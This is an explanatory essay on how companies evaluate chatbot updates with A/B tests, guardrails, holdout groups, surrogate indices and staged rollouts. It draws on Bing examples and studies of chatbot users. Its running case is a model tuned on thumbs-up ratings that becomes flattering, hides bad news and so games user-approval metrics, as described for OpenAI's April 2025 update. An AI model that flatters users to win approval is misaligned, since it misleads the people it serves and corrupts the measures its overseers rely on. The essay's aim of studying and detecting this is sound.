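An A/B test can supply the conversations that offline tests lack. The company gives the new version to a random group of users. If the candle-seller is in that group, she talks to the new version from her first message, and everything she writes afterwards responds to its answers. The company still has to choose what to compare, but because users are assigned at random, any difference too large to be luck must come from the version.

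### When the test repeats the training signal

In an earlier illustration, tuning on thumbs-up ratings raised the share of flattering answers from 10% to 94% and the thumbs-up rate from 61% to 69%. Suppose the company tests that model live and again counts thumbs-up. With 1,000 answers from each version, it would measure a gain of roughly 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 13 points. With a million answers from each, the interval would narrow to 8.3 to 8.5 points. The company would then be almost certain that users press the button more often, but the test would still not have measured flattery.

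Adding a closely related measure to an A/B test doesn't help much. Flattery can raise both side-by-side preferences and usage, so the good results in OpenAI's April 2025 test may all have come from flattery.

A test on the trained signal is still worth running, because it can show that training failed even by its own standard. Meta's reward models favoured version 12 of its character chatbot, but a seven-day live test showed that they were wrong. A good result, as with Meta's hearts, shows only that the optimisation worked.

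Search engines had a similar problem long before chatbots. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that made Microsoft's Bing show very poor results to some users during a test. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. The bug therefore looked like a success by Bing's long-term goals, which were a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search.

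The researchers split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

$$\text{queries} = \text{users} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A session ends after 30 minutes without activity, and the design of the test fixes the number of users. Queries per session should fall if people find what they want sooner, but they also fall when people give up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore prefer to measure sessions per user, since satisfied people come back.

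That reasoning is less convincing for a chatbot, since flattery can also bring people back.

Recording errors can also look like improvements. When Bing's engineers added code that slightly delayed the page after a click, recorded clicks went up because browsers had more time to send the record of each click. Kohavi and colleagues recommend continuous A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version. If more than about 5% of those tests show a significant difference, something is wrong with the test system.

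### Measures that add information

The company needs at least some measures that can get worse while users remain happy with the answers.

| Measure | Example for the business assistant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | The booking appears in the restaurant's system | Many requests have no result to check |
| Later corrections | The user returns within a month to fix a figure | People who never notice the error don't return |
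| Considered judgement | Two weeks later, a survey asks whether the advice helped | Few people reply, and some still don't know |
| Expert review | An accountant checks the figures in sampled answers | Reviewers are expensive and see private material |
| Guardrails by group | Flattery must not rise among new users | Small groups need a larger test |

Task completion often needs a rough definition. In a talk published by VWO, a speaker explains that Bing treats a click as successful if the user doesn't return to the results within 20 seconds. That definition would also count a click that leads to a convincing but false page. For a chatbot that uses tools, the log is usually better evidence of task completion than what the user does next.

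Surveys have an advantage over reaction buttons because the company can choose whom to ask. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a summary of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) point out that a small share of users often produces most of the reactions, whereas a survey can go to a random sample. The company can also ask about something more specific than a heart reaction conveys, such as whether a post was informative or worth the user's time.

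According to the same workshop, broad questions about well-being rarely show a difference in an ordinary test. The likely effects are small. Detecting a change of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,600 replies per version, but detecting 0.01 takes about 157,000. If 2% of users reply, detecting the smaller change takes nearly eight million users per version. A survey about one particular answer is more practical, though it gives less information about the user's life.

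Expert reviewers can catch the made-up growth rate that the candle-seller missed. As in the offline tests, they should read a random sample without version labels. Software can remove names and account numbers first, but a detailed business plan may still identify its owner, and removing more details may make the advice impossible to judge. The company could instead ask users for permission to read their conversations, which is fairer to them, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

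A guardrail metric stops a gain on the main measure from hiding a loss elsewhere. Bing (2013) describes a test of extra links in advertisements, meant to raise revenue per user without worsening key measures of user engagement. Revenue rose, but those measures got worse. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, warns that a company judging changes by revenue alone could end up covering its site with advertisements. For a chatbot, the company should apply the guardrails separately to each important group of users, because a few users who reward bad advice barely affect the average.

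### Novelty and false trends

People may use a new feature more at first because it is new, which is called a novelty effect. *Evaluating for the Long Term* gives the example of badges on Pinterest, which raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. The opposite, a primacy effect, occurs when experienced users do worse until they get used to a change.

However, many apparent trends are noise. Kohavi and colleagues show a test in which both groups used the same version, yet the measured effect began well below zero and climbed for four days. When there is no real effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the 95% range for a 21-day test, and the measured effect then tends to drift back towards zero. To check for a real novelty effect, a developer can look only at new users, who have no old habits, or leave out the first week.

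Running an A/B test longer doesn't always make its result more precise. At Bing, the confidence interval for sessions per user hardly narrowed over a month, because differences between users grew about as fast as the data accumulated. A company that relies on this measure needs more users in the test to get a more precise result.

A short test can also underestimate a real effect. Participants in the workshop behind *Evaluating for the Long Term* said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a seven-day test shows only about 15% of it.

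### Holdout groups and reversed results

A company can look for slow effects by keeping a small random group of users on the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one. Cunningham and colleagues report that tests before a launch typically run for one or two weeks, while comparisons with such holdout groups run for six to twelve months. Some long comparisons have reversed the early result.

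| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality checks from its ranking | Posts shown to users up about 0.4% after a month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the holdout group after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |

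These reversals are probably exceptions. *Evaluating for the Long Term* suggests that published accounts exaggerate their frequency because surprising results are more interesting. Kohavi and colleagues found no experiment at Microsoft in which novelty or primacy turned a significant result into a significant one in the opposite direction. But *Evaluating for the Long Term* does list changes to content quality among the areas where reversals are more common. Flattery seems to belong there because, like clickbait, it attracts users at first and may disappoint them later.

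The late results in the table still measure activity, not whether users were better off. If flattered users keep coming back for years, a flattering model will score higher even in a long test of activity.

Holdouts are also hard to use with a model that changes often. If the company releases an update every month, a six-month comparison measures the combined effect of six updates. The company also has to keep giving the holdout group an old model that it may believe gives worse answers.

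### The surrogate index

Companies that can't wait for a long-term outcome often predict it from short-term measures. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed a formal method for this, the surrogate index. Let *A* be 1 for users with the new version and 0 for the others, *S* the short-term measures, *X* what the company knew about each user beforehand, and *Y* the long-term outcome. The company uses older data to estimate the average outcome for each combination of *S* and *X*, and then compares the predictions for the two groups:

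$$h(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S=s,\, X=x\,], \qquad \text{predicted effect} = \mathbb{E}[\,h(S,X) \mid A=1\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,h(S,X) \mid A=0\,]$$

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. Users must get their version at random, at least among people with the same *X*. The link between short-term measures and the outcome must be the same in the old data as in the test. And the treatment must affect the outcome only through the short-term measures, a condition called surrogacy:

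$$Y \perp A \mid S, X$$

Once we know a user's short-term reactions and background, also knowing which version she had must not improve our prediction of her long-term outcome.

Flattery breaks this condition. In a made-up example, 60% of past users who rated the assistant highly said six months later that its advice had served them well, compared with 40% of the others. The new version raises the share of high ratings from 50% to 60%, so the index predicts that the share of well-served users will rise from 50% to 52%. But the new version gets those ratings by leaving out bad news, which takes five percentage points off a user's chance of being well served, whatever rating they give, so the true share falls to 47%.

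Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that it can also arise when the whole effect passes through the short-term measures, if something unobserved, such as a liking for chatbots, influences both those measures and the outcome.

Adding more short-term measures makes the condition easier to satisfy. If the company also records whether each answer named the flaw in the plan, the index can account for the missing warning. But somebody has to think of that measure, and the old data must show how much it matters. A permanent change adds another difficulty, because the new model keeps giving advice after the short-term measurements end.

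The method has worked well for some business outcomes. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from the index after the first month were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with results after 63 days in 200 tests at Netflix. The two led to the same conclusion about 95% of the time.

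That agreement is weak evidence because it includes tests with no clear effect at either date. Among the changes that looked worth launching after 63 days, the early estimate missed at least a fifth. Zhang and colleagues also used early readings of the same measure to predict later ones, which is easier than predicting well-being from thumbs ratings.

The index is least reliable when the company has deliberately pushed up the short-term measures. An expert quoted in *Evaluating for the Long Term* gives the example of a company that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it used to. Training a chatbot on thumbs ratings and then using them to forecast its long-term value carries the same risk.

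### Longer studies of chatbot users

Several randomised studies have followed chatbot users for weeks and measured more than engagement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant to flattery. The researchers assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks.

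People who used the sycophantic version felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful than those who used the neutral one, but by the end they were less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A company predicting this outcome from helpfulness ratings would probably have got the direction wrong.

The difference is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, and their general mood didn't differ. The topics also involved questionable decisions, such as neglecting sleep, so flattery was more likely to do harm than in everyday use. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, so letting users compare the versions doesn't remove the preference for flattery.

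Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence of a novelty effect in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal activity of a Llama model to make it more or less likely to seek a relationship with the user, and 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five variants every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking variants 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. At that rate, a seven-day test would have ended with the gap still near 10.

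Attachment did not fade in the same way. People who used relationship-seeking variants were sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness grew faster over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in the future. Yet they scored neither better nor worse on measures of emotional and social health. Continued use is therefore an unreliable sign of benefit, because people may want to keep using something they enjoy less.

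Not every study finds an effect of the chatbot's design. In a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), heavy users did worse. But the conditions that researchers assigned at random had no significant effect, as *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) notes. Loneliness fell slightly over the month, but every participant used a chatbot, so the study warns that the drop could be due to holidays or the season.

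An ordinary A/B test also can't show how using the product compares with not using it, because both groups use it. If both versions make people lonelier by the same amount, the test shows no difference. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by asking 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely and saw more people in person. Emotional state and general well-being didn't change significantly.

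Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the effect probably didn't come from companionship. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. How much time people usually spent with AI didn't predict how much they benefited from stopping, which is another reason not to use time spent as a measure of harm.

Chatbots designed to support well-being can help their users. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found small improvements in loneliness and belonging among students who used one. Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year, but without random assignment, and only 439 of the original 1,182 completed the second survey.

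### Releasing in stages

The company can give the new version to a few people before testing it on many, and increase the number only if nothing goes wrong. The sizes and rules below are an illustration.

| Stage | Who gets the new version | What it can find | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 1,000 volunteers | Obvious faults that people can describe | Several volunteers report the same serious fault |
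| Small random share | 0.01% of users | Changes in ordinary conversations | Reviewers confirm one severe harm linked to the version |
| Larger random share | 1% of users | Slower changes and effects on small groups | Any guardrail exceeds its margin |
| Full release with holdout | All but 1% | Effects over months | The holdout group does better on considered surveys |

Even a very small first stage can reveal a serious problem. Google DeepMind researchers ran a two-day pilot with 119 people to check the software before their main experiment (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026, *Tailored to you*). When they read the conversations, they noticed that the model sometimes made the conversations more emotional, so they changed its instructions.

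Volunteers don't represent other users well, though, and a small group will usually miss rare harms. If a fault seriously affects one user in 10,000, a group of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including anyone affected. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. In a product that size, releasing the fault to 0.01% of users would reach 50,000 people and seriously affect about five. Releasing it immediately to 1% would seriously affect about 500.

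A slower release also limits how many people a fault reaches. If OpenAI's April update had still been at 5% of users when the fault became clear, it would have reached about 25 million weekly users instead of all of them.

The company should write down the rollback triggers before the first stage, for the same reason that it fixes its pass margins before training. It also has to allow for repeated checking, because ten evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% level give about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. An unnecessary rollback is usually a less serious mistake than missing a severe harm, but the company can require stronger evidence before it rolls back a small change in tone.

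Some problems won't trigger any rule, as with the expert testers' unease about OpenAI's April model. One named person should therefore be able to stop a launch on qualitative grounds, and that person's bonus shouldn't depend on user growth. To keep the veto from becoming a matter of taste, that person could write down the concern and give the team a few days to test it. For example, if testers say the model validates people too eagerly, reviewers can count how often each version does so.

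Restoring the old model doesn't necessarily undo the new model's effects on users. Kohavi and colleagues still saw a difference in Bing users' behaviour three months after a bug gave them a very bad experience. The company should follow the affected users after a rollback and assign users to groups again for the next test, because leftover effects could distort its results.

### Delay, exposure and consent

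Every stage delays improvements as well as faults. If the new version gives better medical advice, most users get worse advice for another month during a month-long test. A company that updates its model every few hours can't run a month-long test on each version, though it can compare users of the latest version with a holdout group.

The main argument for live testing is that nobody can list every fault beforehand. OpenAI concluded from the April update that its evaluations won't catch everything and that real use helps reveal subtle changes in tone or style. This is a good reason to begin with a small group of users, but not to skip offline tests, since users shouldn't have to discover a fault that the company could have found without them.

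Consent is harder in an ordinary A/B test, because users usually don't know they are taking part. By contrast, the study by OpenAI and MIT had approval from an ethics board and, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), participants gave explicit, informed consent and received $100. Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants' welfare throughout. Akbulut and colleagues told people afterwards which version they had used and let them have their data deleted.

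A company can reply that it could have released the new version to everyone without asking, so testing it on 1% exposes fewer people. This defence is reasonable when the company doesn't know which version is better, but much weaker when staff already suspect a particular harm. Bing once deliberately gave some users worse search results to see how they would react, and those users gradually came back less often. It would be indefensible to deliberately give worse advice to people in a crisis.

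Asking for consent changes who takes part. Zhao and colleagues could include only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who depended on it most. A workable compromise is to test tone or speed under the product's normal terms, and to ask users for explicit consent before testing anything that staff think might affect loneliness, dependence or a serious personal decision. Results from the tests that require consent would apply mainly to the kind of people who agree to take part.
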